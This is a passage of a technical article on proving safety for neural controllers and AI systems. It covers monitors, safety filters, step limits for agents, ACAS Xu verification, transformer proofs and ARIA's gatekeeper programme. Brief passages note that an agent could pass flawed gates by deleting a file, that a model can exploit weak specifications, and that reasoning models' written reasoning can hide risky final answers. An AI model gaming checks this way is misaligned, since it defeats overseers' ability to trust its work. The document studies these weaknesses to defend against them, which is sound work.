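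Nesti and colleagues applied Simplex to an inverted pendulum, which a motor keeps upright by moving the arm it is attached to. The high-performance controller was a network with 128 hidden neurons, and the fallback was a linear rule. The state x consists of two angles and two speeds. The team estimated that the fallback can recover from states inside the ellipsoid xᵀPx < 1, where P is a fixed matrix. The monitor switches to the fallback when xᵀPx reaches 1 and returns control to the network when it drops below 0.1. When the pendulum was pushed hard, the monitor switched to the fallback, which recovered it.

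This check uses the current state, although the theorem requires checking the next one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a single bad action could carry the pendulum beyond recovery before the monitor reacts. They avoided predicting the next state to save computing time, and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

In the running example, suppose the fallback is u = -0.7x, the actuator can supply 0.7 and the monitor checks only that |x| ≤ 1. At x = 1, the network can output 0.7, and the next state can be 1.2 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 2. To keep the state in [-1, 1] without a prediction, the monitor would have to switch to the fallback as soon as |x| exceeds 1/6, which leaves the network in control of only a sixth of the range.

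Simplex can also handle a network whose output arrives too late. In the pendulum system, the network runs under Linux, which does not guarantee response times. The fallback and the monitor run under a real-time operating system in an isolated part of the same chip. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor checks whether a new action has arrived and whether the state is safe. If an action misses the deadline, the fallback takes over. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest action took 3.976 milliseconds to arrive, within the control period of 4 milliseconds.

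A monitor can also compute reachable sets while the system runs and switch to the fallback controller before those sets touch the unsafe states. This can let the network keep control longer than a fixed ellipsoid does, but the computation has to finish within the control period.

### Adding a deadline

A filter can keep a system safe even if the system never stops. In the running example, suppose the network outputs u = -0.2x. At x = 0.5 the action is -0.1, and without disturbance the next state is 0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5. The action passes the check |1.2x + u| ≤ 0.9 at every step, so the state stays at 0.5 for ever, outside the stopped set |x| ≤ 0.25.

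A filter can even prevent a system from halting when it would have halted without one. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) start with controllers that reach their target without a filter. Once a filter is added, the system may circle forever or come to rest in the wrong place. For example, a robot whose goal lies behind an obstacle may stop in front of the obstacle because the filter cancels every move towards the goal. For linear plants, Chen and colleagues adjust the controller and filter together, which removed some of the unwanted resting points in their simulations.

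A countdown guarantees a halt whatever the network does. In the running example, the filter runs for T steps, and then the fallback u = -0.7x takes over permanently. The filter ensures that |x| is at most 1 at step T. From there, as the ranking function proof showed, the fallback brings the state into |x| ≤ 0.25 within four steps and keeps it there. The system therefore halts by step T + 4.

Meeting the deadline requires a stronger actuator than staying in bounds does. At x = 1, an action of 0.3 is enough to stay in bounds, but the fallback uses 0.7. If the actuator can supply only 0.4, the fallback takes up to seven steps instead of four. If it can supply only 0.3, the proof fails because a constant disturbance of 0.1 can hold the state at 1.2 - 0.3 + 0.1 = 1 indefinitely.

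The fallback must also keep control. If the monitor returned control to the network once |x| ≤ 0.25, the network could push the state out again, and this could repeat forever.

Engineers can instead design the filter to make |x| shrink at every step until the state reaches the stopped set. Outside that set, the filter would allow only actions with |1.2x + u| ≤ |x| - 0.125, so |x| would fall by at least 0.025 per step even under the worst disturbance. Inside, it would require |1.2x + u| ≤ 0.15, which keeps the state there. This makes |x| a ranking function for every possible network. The system halts within 30 steps, and an actuator that can supply 0.325 is strong enough. However, the network can only move the state toward the stopped set, whereas the countdown leaves it T steps to do useful work.

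### Stopping a real machine

The usual fallback for an industrial machine is a category 0, 1 or 2 stop. The categories differ in what must keep working for the machine to stop and stay stopped.

| Category | Power | What has to keep working |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off at once | Brakes or friction |
| 1 | Stays on until the machine stands still, then goes off | The controller and drives until standstill, then brakes or friction |
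| 2 | Stays on | The drives, and a monitor that checks that the machine stays where it stopped |

A category 0 stop needs no working controller, but Schneider Electric describes it as uncontrolled. Designers choose a machine's stop categories based on a risk assessment, and the choices vary between robots. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) tested three robot arms. The UR10e's emergency stop was a category 1 stop that kept the arm on its planned path, and only a fault or an exceeded limit could trigger a category 0 stop. A KUKA Cybertech arm offered only a category 2 stop and a category 1 stop that kept the arm on its path.

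A walking robot falls over when its power is cut, but safety standards for machinery assume that a machine without power is safe. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "fail-passive gap". A humanoid is safe only while it actively balances, so its fallback depends on its own balancing software. In the conventional emergency stop that the paper uses for comparison, two switches cut the power, and their combined rate of dangerous failures is 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one in 79,000 years. Nobody has established such a rate for the balancing software.

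A Siemens team built a safety system around a Unitree G1 humanoid that moves small cubes between two workstations. If a person crosses a light curtain or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller sends the robot a radio command to stand still. The robot also stops if it loses the radio signal. The team cut the connection in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. Twelve successes are weak evidence of reliability, because a system with a 22% failure rate would still pass all 12 trials about one time in 20.

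They put the worst-case response time at about 1.1 seconds, a total that assumes the normal radio delay of up to 39 milliseconds. If the signal fails, the robot may wait up to 192 milliseconds before it reacts, which raises the total to almost 1.3 seconds. The standard for placing light curtains assumes that people walk at 1.6 metres per second, so someone could cover about 2 metres in that time. The robot's workspace measures 3 metres by 1.5.

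Whether a humanoid can stop safely also depends on when the stop command arrives. A robot with one foot in the air has to finish its step first. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) call a state stoppable if a given fallback has at least a chosen probability of bringing the robot to a stable standing pose within a time limit, without a fall or a forbidden collision.

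This is the condition Simplex requires of its set R, but nobody can compute such a set exactly for a humanoid. Sun and colleagues instead ran the fallback in simulation from many states and trained a network to predict whether it would succeed. They concentrated the simulations on states where the network's predictions were poor. On the real robot, the monitor triggers the stop when the predicted chance of success falls below the threshold. Because the monitor is a trained network, it can misclassify a state as safe when the robot would fall from it.

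### A judge with a default output

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose a filter for AI systems in general. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI program always behaves as intended, so they recommend building systems that are known from their design to do so. In their filter, a program called a *judge* receives the AI's input and output and approves or rejects the output. If the judge rejects it, the system returns a default output that the judge is known to approve. The combined system therefore returns only outputs that the judge approves, whatever model it contains.

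The proof requires the model to finish, because the judge needs an output to examine. Each pass through the network finishes, but an agent program that calls the model in a loop may not. Some methods for improving a model's reasoning make this problem worse by suppressing the model's signal that it has finished, so that it thinks for longer. Melo and colleagues ensure that the model stops by using a counter outside it, or a parameter inside it that forces a final output after a set number of steps. They suggest limiting the number of final states to about 32 so that specialists can examine each one.

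The default output must be safe in every situation. Melo and colleagues assume that the judge approves at least one output for every input, which resembles the non-blocking condition for shields. In the running example, the obvious default, u = 0, is safe only when |x| is at most 0.75. From x = 1, it can take the state to 1.3. An aircraft in flight may have no safe fixed default, since any single command may be wrong for its position. The default therefore often has to be a verified fallback controller whose output depends on the state.

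The counter also proves only that the program halts. The plant can keep moving afterwards, as it does in the running example when u stays at zero, so the plant needs a separate proof.

Melo and colleagues also argue that once a system always halts, its other properties become decidable. This is true if its inputs have a fixed length, because a computer can in principle try them all, but it is false if the inputs can be any length. Given any program M, one can write a second program that takes a number n, runs M for n steps, and outputs 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. The second program always halts, but deciding whether it outputs 1 for some n would solve the halting problem for M.

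The paper's last proposal is to give the AI a reason to stop. It defines the system's utility as U = R(s) - C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that grows with time t. After some time T, the cost exceeds any possible reward. The paper claims that this guarantees an eventual halt, but the guarantee holds only if the system maximises U and the cost stops growing when the system halts. The paper itself warns that a trained model may pursue a different goal from the one its designers specified. A network that outputs -0.2x holds the state at 0.5 for ever, however large a penalty its designers wrote into the training objective. A step counter halts the system whatever the model's goals are, provided that the model cannot change the counter.

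### Step limits for language-model agents

Several papers from 2026 prove that agents built on language models stop within a set number of steps. Most of the proofs use a counter or a budget as a ranking function.

*λ_A* (2026), a formal language for describing agents, shows that an agent with a limit of n steps ends within n steps, even if the model never signals that it has finished. The total cost is at most n times the cost of the most expensive call. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) uses budgets for tool calls and for text instead of a step limit. Its proof requires every round to use at least a fixed positive amount ζ of one budget. The number of rounds is then at most the sum of the two budgets divided by ζ, rounded up.

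*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) studies a loop that repeatedly revises a draft and normally stops when the meaning hardly changes. The paper proves that the loop ends within a maximum number of rounds for any sequence of drafts, because the limit on rounds applies unconditionally. It measures whether the drafts settle down but does not prove that they will.

A step limit does not limit running time if a step never ends, so the proof for *λ_A* assumes that every call to a model or tool finishes. *FAOPs* (2026), a method for describing agent workflows, explicitly requires a maximum number of rounds for every loop, enforceable limits on time and cost for every action, and a deadline for every request to a person, who may never answer. Every run then either finishes or reports failure within limits that can be calculated in advance. *FAOPs* warns that a timeout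 on the agent's own computer does not limit the cost of an operation that keeps running on someone else's.

Limits are harder to prove when a failure late in a workflow can send work back to an earlier stage. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, study workflows in which each stage has a worker, usually an AI agent, and a *gate*, a separate program that checks the result. Stage v may make at most m_v attempts. A repair repeats an earlier stage and everything that depends on it, and gives those stages their full number of attempts again. If the whole workflow may carry out at most R repairs, the total number of attempts is at most

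(R + 1) × (the sum of all the m_v).

With three stages, five attempts per stage and two repairs, the system can make at most 3 × 15 = 45 attempts, because it gets up to 15 before the first repair and up to 15 after each repair. The ranking function is a pair of numbers, the repairs left and the attempts left, compared in that order. Each attempt lowers the second number. A repair raises the second number but lowers the first, which never goes back up.

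A single limit on repairs must cover the whole workflow. If each stage had its own limit and every repair reset it, two stages could send work back to each other forever. The count must also survive a restart, so the software reads it from a permanent log. When Bhardwaj and colleagues removed this feature as a test, the program never stopped.

A test of the step limit used a real loop with a maximum of ten attempts and a worker that repaired one faulty record per attempt. The number of attempts matched the prediction in all nine cases. With 12 or 16 faulty records, the loop stopped after ten attempts with the work unfinished. On another occasion, a loop used up all its attempts on every run because the agent was returning empty output, so it halted as proved but got no work done.

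The team also found six limits that its software declared but did not enforce. Other errors were in the gates, 47 of which accepted work when the thing they were supposed to check was missing, so an agent could pass by deleting a file. After repairs, the gates rejected all 209 deliberately damaged results in the test set. When the team then damaged results in new ways, the gates accepted 23.3% of them.

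## Proofs about the weights and proofs about the interface

An *internal proof* uses the weights of a particular network, as the verifier α,β-CROWN does. An *interface proof*, such as the proof behind a safety filter, relies only on limits placed on the network's inputs and outputs, so it holds whatever the network computes. *Enumeration* runs the network on every input in a finite list, also without examining the weights.

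All three methods can prove that the running example stays in [-1, 1]. For an internal proof, a verifier bounds the two neurons and shows that |1.2x + u| ≤ 0.9 for every x in [-1, 1]. For an interface proof, a filter enforces the same inequality while the system runs.

Enumeration requires a change to the loop, because [-1, 1] contains infinitely many states. Suppose software divides the interval into 20 cells, each 0.1 wide, and gives the network the centre of the current cell instead of x. The network can then receive only 20 inputs, so 20 runs are enough to find every output it can produce. For the cell from 0.9 to 1, the network receives 0.95 and outputs -0.665, so the next state is at most 1.2 - 0.665 + 0.1 = 0.635. No other cell leads to a state further from zero, so the loop with rounding stays in bounds. Without the rounding, the 20 runs would prove nothing about inputs between the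 centres.

| | Internal proof | Enumeration | Interface proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | One network, every input in a continuous set | One network, every input in a finite list | Every network, every state in the safe set |
| Cost as the network grows | An exact check can double in cost with each unstable neuron | Rises in line with the cost of one run | Does not change |
| Cost as the inputs multiply | Rises, steeply if the verifier splits the input box | Rises exponentially | Depends on the plant, not the network |
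| After retraining | Repeat the check | Repeat the runs | Still valid |
| Properties it can express | Any formula relating inputs to outputs, or the loop's behaviour if there is a plant model | The same, for the listed inputs | Only limits that a filter, fallback or counter can enforce |

An interface proof cannot show that the network performs its task well. In the running example, the filter keeps the state in bounds even if the network outputs random numbers. The proof also cannot explain why the network produced an action, since it would also hold for a network that produced the same action by a different computation.

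An internal proof can establish competence if someone can write competence as a formula. But the proof then covers only the behaviour in that formula and doesn't limit what the network does in situations the formula leaves out.

### ACAS Xu in closed loop

A formula about a single pass through a network can leave out unsafe behavior in the closed loop. Researchers had tested many verification methods on single-pass properties of the networks from an early ACAS Xu prototype, yet Bak and Tran found near misses in the closed loop even under ideal conditions.

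The system chooses among its 45 networks using the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which it rounds to one of nine values. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons. An encounter can last more than two minutes, with a new advisory every second, so an internal proof would have to follow sets of states through many switches between networks.

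Bak and Tran used enumeration instead. They added a step that rounds the aircraft's relative position, heading and speeds before they enter the network, starting with cells of 500 feet, 1.5 degrees and 100 feet per second. They divided up the near misses rather than the starting states, which gave 4 cells for position, 240 for heading, 11 for the aircraft's own speed and 12 for the intruder's. Combined with five previous advisories and two kinds of vertical motion, these made 1,267,200 pieces to check.

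For each piece, the program searches backwards:

1. It assumes a particular advisory and undoes one second of flight. The advisory fixes the rate of turn, which makes the plant linear for that second, so this step is exact.
2. It lists the cells that overlap the resulting set and runs the networks on them.
3. It keeps only the cells in which a network really issues the assumed advisory.
4. It repeats the process from those cells. If none are left, the piece is unreachable. If a cell lies more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, where the system is not yet active, a permitted start leads to a near miss.

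If a failure does not recur on the original networks, without rounding, the program makes the cells smaller and searches again.

In one of the real failures it found, a slow aircraft meets a fast intruder. The networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but that is already too late. In another, the advice flips from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near miss, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from -180 to 180 degrees. Both numbers describe the same direction, but they are far apart as inputs to a network, and Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the failure.

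Many failures involved a slow aircraft, so Bak and Tran restricted their safety proof to fast ones. The proof applies to the rounded system, with cells of 250 feet and 50 feet per second, and covered 3.7 million cases on a machine with 128 virtual processors. It checks the separation only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, close 2,400 feet in that time, so they could pass through the 500-foot zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

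Enumeration took little computation here because the method only had to run the networks. An earlier proof for a simpler related system, with half as many neurons per layer and fixed speeds, took 227 processor-hours. Using the same speeds but the larger ACAS Xu networks, Bak and Tran finished in 60.6 seconds, or about two processor-hours. The method would work for a network of any size or design, but not for one that reads camera images, because the number of cells grows too quickly with the number of inputs. Even with the five rounded inputs used here, halving every cell size produces 32 times as many cells.

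Engineers originally evaluated the networks with 1.5 million simulated encounters and estimated the chance of a near miss at about 1 in 10,000. The usual measure of success compares the number of near misses with and without the system. A system can do well on this measure and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

Bak and Tran's simulations also gave a misleading picture of which speeds were dangerous. With both aircraft at the same altitude, the simulated failures clustered around a very fast intruder and a very slow own aircraft, with average speeds of 998 and 133 feet per second. The own aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second in these failures, but the backward search found a failure at 882. An engineer relying on the simulations might have concluded that flying at 500 feet per second was safe.

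### Transformers and changes to a single word

Language models are much harder to verify than ACAS Xu. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 and lists scaling to large, complex models as an open problem.

The main difficulty, as with image transformers, is bounding products of computed values. These products come from the *attention* layers, which set how much each word influences the others, and a verifier has to enclose each product between planes. For example, if q and k both range over [-1, 1], then q - k + 1 and k - q + 1 are both valid upper bounds on their product. At q = 1 and k = -1, where the product is -1, the first bound gives 3 and the second gives exactly -1. These two values swap at q = -1 and k = 1.

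An earlier verifier always used the same one of these two planes. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) mix the two planes in a proportion α and search for the α that gives the tightest bound, as α,β-CROWN does for ReLUs.

Liu and colleagues tested the new method on ten models that judge whether a review is positive or negative. Eight have between one and six layers, and the other two are versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. A transformer represents each word as a list of numbers, and the property to prove is that the verdict stays the same when the numbers for one word change by up to a given amount. For six-layer models, the new method could prove this for changes up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier verifier could. Liu and colleagues still describe transformer verification as being "at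 a very early stage", and the property does not require the verdict to be correct.

### Compact proofs

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out the algorithm a network has learned by studying its weights. Researchers who understand that algorithm may be able to prove much more about the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and name the largest.

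Each transformer has a single attention layer, and all of them learned the same method. They give more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and then copy whichever number gets the most.

There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so checking every one gives the exact accuracy. The other proofs use knowledge of the algorithm to save work, but they can guarantee only a lower limit on the accuracy. The table shows averages over 151 transformers trained from different random starting weights.

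| Proof | Approximate arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers, with a correction for averages | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without the correction | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Because of this, the transformer is right on an input if it is right on every sequence that combines the input's largest number, its last number and at most one of its other numbers. The proof is about four million times shorter than enumeration, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

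Going down to pairs saves only another factor of 16 and loses 25 points. The proof now has to bound several terms separately even though they depend on the same number. The same mistake made the running example's computed range explode when a tool bounded x and u separately. The correction moves the average of one term into another before bounding them, which preserves part of the connection between them.

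Such a proof consists of a general theorem, which holds for any weights in a transformer of this design, and a calculation on the particular weights. After retraining, only the calculation has to be repeated. The result is always a valid lower limit, but it may be too low to be useful if the new network has learned a different algorithm.

The main obstacle to proofs about larger models is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. Real weights never match the neat algorithm exactly. The differences mostly cancel out, but unless a proof can explain why, it must assume that they all add up. A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically sum to about 0.1, but in the worst case they sum to 1. In the team's experiments, simplifying each weight matrix separately gave an error bound orders of magnitude above the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing.

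Later work has refined the method but not overcome this obstacle. People also had to write a new proof by hand for every model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) offers a way to automate the proofs using a *crosscoder*, a trained dictionary that describes the activity in all of a model's layers as combinations of the same features. The proof compares the dictionary's description with the real activity, one layer at a time. At each layer, the error so far is multiplied by a factor that depends on how sharply the layer responds to changes, and then a new error is added. If that factor were 2, an error of 0.01 would grow to about 41 after 12 layers.

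For a 33-million-weight model that writes simple stories, the resulting bound is meaningful within a single layer but not for the whole model. Part of the error comes from features that interact inside the same neuron. Training the dictionary to avoid these interactions raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, but made the dictionary's overall description about 20% less accurate.

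### Proofs about explanations

Other researchers prove that an explanation of a model is accurate, not that the model behaves well. To interpret a language model, they often train a *replacement network* that imitates one of the model's layers using features people can label. A safety auditor might then block a request because a feature labelled "pathogen" is active.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how easily such readings change. In their example, rewording a request about a bacterial culture makes the dominant features describe workplace culture instead, so the auditor would let the request through even though its meaning is the same.

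A network verifier bounded the difference between a replacement network and the layer it imitates in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The difference was substantial in every layer and larger in later ones. Taking the verifier's bounds into account when training one replacement network reduced the proved limit by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of its 20 strongest features provably survived rewording. This may be partly because GPT-2 itself is sensitive to rewording, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time.

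These results do not combine into a proof about the whole of GPT-2. To connect them, each layer's possible outputs would have to fit inside the set of inputs that the next layer's proof covers. At layer 6, that set was about five times too small. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly proves statements about attention, such as which words receive the most, over a small neighbourhood of one input.

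In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) reached a complete proof at GPT-2's scale by rebuilding the part of the model that closes a quotation with the right mark, single or double. Somani removed operations that are hard to verify, replaced some attention heads with short programs and isolated a small circuit that does the task. A solver then proved in 67 seconds that the circuit picks the right mark for all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. It also proved that changing any of the numbers entering the output layer by up to 0.01 never alters the choice. The proof does not apply to the original model or to other prompts, and the solver found a counterexample outside the list.

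A smaller experiment illustrates why it is hard to prove the reason for a model's behaviour. Somani installed a program in a tiny transformer and retrained the transformer until it performed well again, but it had learned to get the right answers without using the program. A proof about the program would have been correct but would not have explained the transformer's answers. Somani then had to change the training so that the transformer needed the program.

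### Enumerating a language model's responses

Enumeration can handle much larger models because it only requires running them. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) applied it to five language models with 4 to 70 billion weights. For a given prompt, BEAVER computes bounds on the probability that the response passes a test, such as containing no private email address.

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time, and each run gives the probability of every possible next token. The program builds a tree of possible responses and always extends the most probable unfinished one. Suppose finished responses with a total probability of 0.7 have passed the test, others totaling 0.2 have failed, and the remaining 0.1 is unfinished. The true probability of passing is then between 0.7 and 0.8. These limits are correct whenever the program stops, and further runs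 can only tighten them.

Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the response has more than a 10% chance of failing. They took 300 prompts likely to produce toxic text, most of them designed to be adversarial, and limited responses to 32 tokens. For the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, the program proved that 279 prompts were risky and one was safe, leaving 20 undecided. A method that sampled whole responses, with the same limit on runs, proved only 34 risky and none safe. The number of runs did not rise with the size of the model. Llama averaged 511 runs per prompt, while a model with 12 billion weights averaged 595.

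The computation needed rises steeply with the length of the response, and 32 tokens is only a sentence or two. Each result also covers only one prompt and one way of sampling the model's output. By testing randomly chosen prompts, the team could draw statistical conclusions about a wider collection, but not prove that a result holds for every prompt in it.

The program can also check whether a model's written reasoning predicts its answer. Two reasoning models drafted code in their reasoning before giving a final answer. When the draft passed a security test, the final answer was still provably risky 22% of the time for one model and 49% for the other, so someone reading only the reasoning would have missed the risk.

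### What AI-written proofs change

AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, including the answer to Arnold's 1976 question about stability. How much this helps with proofs about neural networks depends on which parts of those proofs are difficult.

AI can do much of the proof writing that people used to do by hand. Ladner and Althoff used it to write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step. The same approach could prove the general theorem in a compact proof, or supply the proof about the physics that VerSAILLE requires before it can check a network.

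The proofs for the four-number task were short because the transformers had learned a simple algorithm. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why a network's errors cancel. If they are right, even a perfect AI mathematician would need something close to enumeration in those cases. AI could still help by designing and training networks that are easier to prove things about, as Somani did by hand.

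Interface proofs will probably benefit most. They concern ordinary programs and equations, where the main cost has been expert labour, and they do not get longer as the model grows. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding tools for this work through its Safeguarded AI programme. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's director, Ammann, argues that current proof software suits people rather than large numbers of AI agents working in parallel. ARIA wants a shared database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof, so that agents can safely build on each other's results.

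For neural controllers, Ammann expects that a direct proof may often be infeasible and that AI will instead search for certificates, such as Lyapunov functions, which are easier to check than to find. Checking them can still take a lot of computation, even for the small systems in earlier sections.

Proof checkers could also help to train AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, points out that it is harder for a model to cheat when it has to prove something for every case than when it only has to pass some tests. A model could still exploit a badly written specification, as the dosing controller does when it avoids overdoses by never giving any drug.

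### The case for provable safety

Some researchers want to use proofs to control AI systems far more capable than people. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that this is the only approach that can guarantee control, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is mathematically impossible. They expect advanced AI to write the proofs, with the help of mechanistic interpretability. A simple program can check a proof even if only a very capable AI could have found it.

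*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three components that such a guarantee needs. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model. In the running example, the world model is the equation for the plant, the specification is that the state stays within [-1, 1], and the verifier produces the proof that it does. The framework can use internal proofs, interface proofs or both.

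ARIA's programme began as an attempt to put this into practice. It aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build support for a rule that powerful AI may act only through a *gatekeeper*, a system that first verifies the AI's proposals.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a phase of its programme that would have paid for specialised AI systems, because it expected ordinary commercial models to gain the same abilities soon. It moved the £18 million set aside for that work to proof tools. By May 2026, Ammann considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and the programme had turned to making society more resilient. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and is focusing first on cybersecurity.

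One leading idea is a formally verified firewall for power grids and water systems that communicate over the internet. Verifying it would require a large-scale interface proof. The proof would cover any attacker within the specification, human or AI, and would not require access to the attacker's weights. The firewall would not prevent an AI from doing harm by routes that don't pass through it.

One objection is that a safety proof is only as good as its definition of safety, and nobody has a formal definition of harm. Wadhwa and colleagues accept this for language models. Their test for toxic text is itself a trained neural network classifier, so a proof that a response is probably not toxic shows only that the classifier would probably not label it toxic.

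They reply that ordinary testing has the same weakness, since benchmarks and red-teaming by people rely on the same classifiers. ARIA responds by working on narrower tasks and helping people examine the specifications. For example, a specification could limit how much an AI's actions raise the probability of a particular harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. Ammann acknowledges that as AI takes over the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check very carefully.

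These replies work for a power grid, where engineers can write down the permitted voltages and frequencies. They are much less convincing for a general assistant, because it can cause harm in ways that nobody thought to list. Narrowing the task makes the proof possible but leaves out much of what Tegmark and Omohundro hoped to guarantee.

One objection is that a proof holds only in its model of the world, and the real world may behave differently. In Bak and Tran's model, the intruder aircraft always flies straight, but a real pilot may turn. How people will react to an AI's advice is even harder to predict, and no equation comes close to describing a whole society.

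Supporters reply that a world model only has to include what actually happens among the possibilities it allows, not predict it exactly. The running example's proof holds for every sequence of disturbances up to 0.1, whatever causes them. ARIA wants its modelling language to handle both known probabilities and uncertainty that nobody can quantify. It also plans to compare the model's predictions with what happens while the system runs, so that people can spot a mistaken model, although the warning may come too late to prevent harm.

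A model that allows for more possibilities leaves fewer provably safe actions. With an actuator that can supply 0.3, the running example can just withstand a disturbance of 0.1. If engineers allow for 0.15 to be cautious, the state can reach 1.2 - 0.3 + 0.15 = 1.05, and no controller can guarantee that it stays in bounds. For a physical machine, engineers can measure the disturbances and buy a stronger motor. For an AI that advises governments or runs a company, nobody yet knows how to write a model broad enough to be true but narrow enough to permit useful actions.

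## The assumptions that connect a proof to a machine

A proof about a control loop shows that the system stays in bounds or halts if certain assumptions hold. These assumptions cover the plant, the sensors, the timing, the computer's arithmetic and the software that produced the proof. Even a correct proof does not apply to a machine that violates one of them, so engineers need to know how much error each assumption allows.

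### The plant model

Suppose the true growth factor of the plant in the running example is a instead of 1.2. The loop then becomes

x' = (a - 0.7)x + w

From a state of 1, the next state can reach a - 0.7 + 0.1, so the proof that the state stays in [-1, 1] holds for growth factors a up to 1.6. Between 1.6 and 1.7, the state can leave [-1, 1] but stays bounded. At 1.65, for example, a disturbance of 0.1 at every step moves it towards 2. At 1.7 and above, it can grow without limit.

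The claim that the system halts in [-0.25, 0.25] is much more fragile. A constant disturbance of 0.1 drives the state towards 0.1/(1.7 - a), which is 0.2 for the assumed plant but 0.25 when the growth factor a is 1.3. With a = 1.3, a run from x = 1 approaches the stopped set without ever reaching it, so an error of about 8% in a is enough to make the claim false.

Engineers can allow for such errors by treating them as extra disturbance. If a could be as high as 1.3, the extra growth is at most 0.1 for any state in [-1, 1]. A proof that allows a disturbance of 0.2 therefore covers this error, and the next state is at most 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The method is simple but conservative. It gives a resting interval of ±0.4 instead of the true ±0.25 because it does not account for the extra growth shrinking along with the state.

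Zenati and Aouf (2026), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach*, compare the uncertain system with a reference model that is known to be robust. They bound how far the two can drift apart when the real plant has delays or dynamics that the model leaves out. If the reference model stays inside the limits by more than that distance, the real system stays inside them too. Their case studies are a single-joint robot arm and the Apollo lander.

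Many benchmark plants are too simple to represent a real machine. In the competition for closed-loop tools, the airplane benchmark sets the aircraft's mass, moments of inertia and gravity all to 1, and folds the aerodynamic forces into the forces that the controller commands. The unicycle benchmark includes a disturbance, but it changes the acceleration by at most 0.0001, which changes the speed by at most 0.001 over the ten-second run. These plants are useful for comparing tools, but a proof about one of them is not evidence about an aircraft or a car.

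A monitor can detect a wrong model while the system runs, when the measured state falls outside the range that the model predicts. From x = 1, the model in the running example predicts a next state between 0.4 and 0.6. If the growth factor is really 1.6, the state moves to 0.9 without any disturbance, and the monitor would detect the error immediately. From x = 0.2, with the same growth factor, the state moves to 0.18, which is inside the predicted range of 0 to 0.2. If a system stays near its resting point, a serious modelling error can therefore go undetected until something pushes the system away.

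### Sensor error

So far, the controller in the running example has read the state exactly. Suppose its reading is wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, so that u = -0.7(x + e) with |e| ≤ 0.1. The loop becomes

x' = 0.5x - 0.7e + w

The last two terms add up to at most 0.07 + 0.1 = 0.17. The state still stays in [-1, 1], but the interval in which it is guaranteed to settle widens from ±0.2 to 0.17/0.5 = ±0.34, so the claim that the system halts in [-0.25, 0.25] is no longer true.

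The table changes one assumption at a time and gives the values for which each claim still holds.

| Assumption | Value in the proof | Stays in [-1, 1] | Halts in [-0.25, 0.25] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth factor | 1.2 | up to 1.6 | below 1.3 |
| Disturbance | 0.1 | up to 0.5 | below 0.125 |
| Reading error | 0 | up to 0.57 | below 0.036 |

A safety filter depends on the sensor too, although its proof holds for any network. At a state of 0.9, the filter from the earlier section changes a proposed action of 0.2 to -0.18. If the sensor reads 0.9 when the state is actually 1, that action lets the next state reach 1.2 - 0.18 + 0.1 = 1.12. To stay safe, the filter must use the worst state consistent with the reading and apply -0.3 instead. An actuator that can supply 0.3 is still strong enough, but the filter changes the network's actions more often.

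### Cameras

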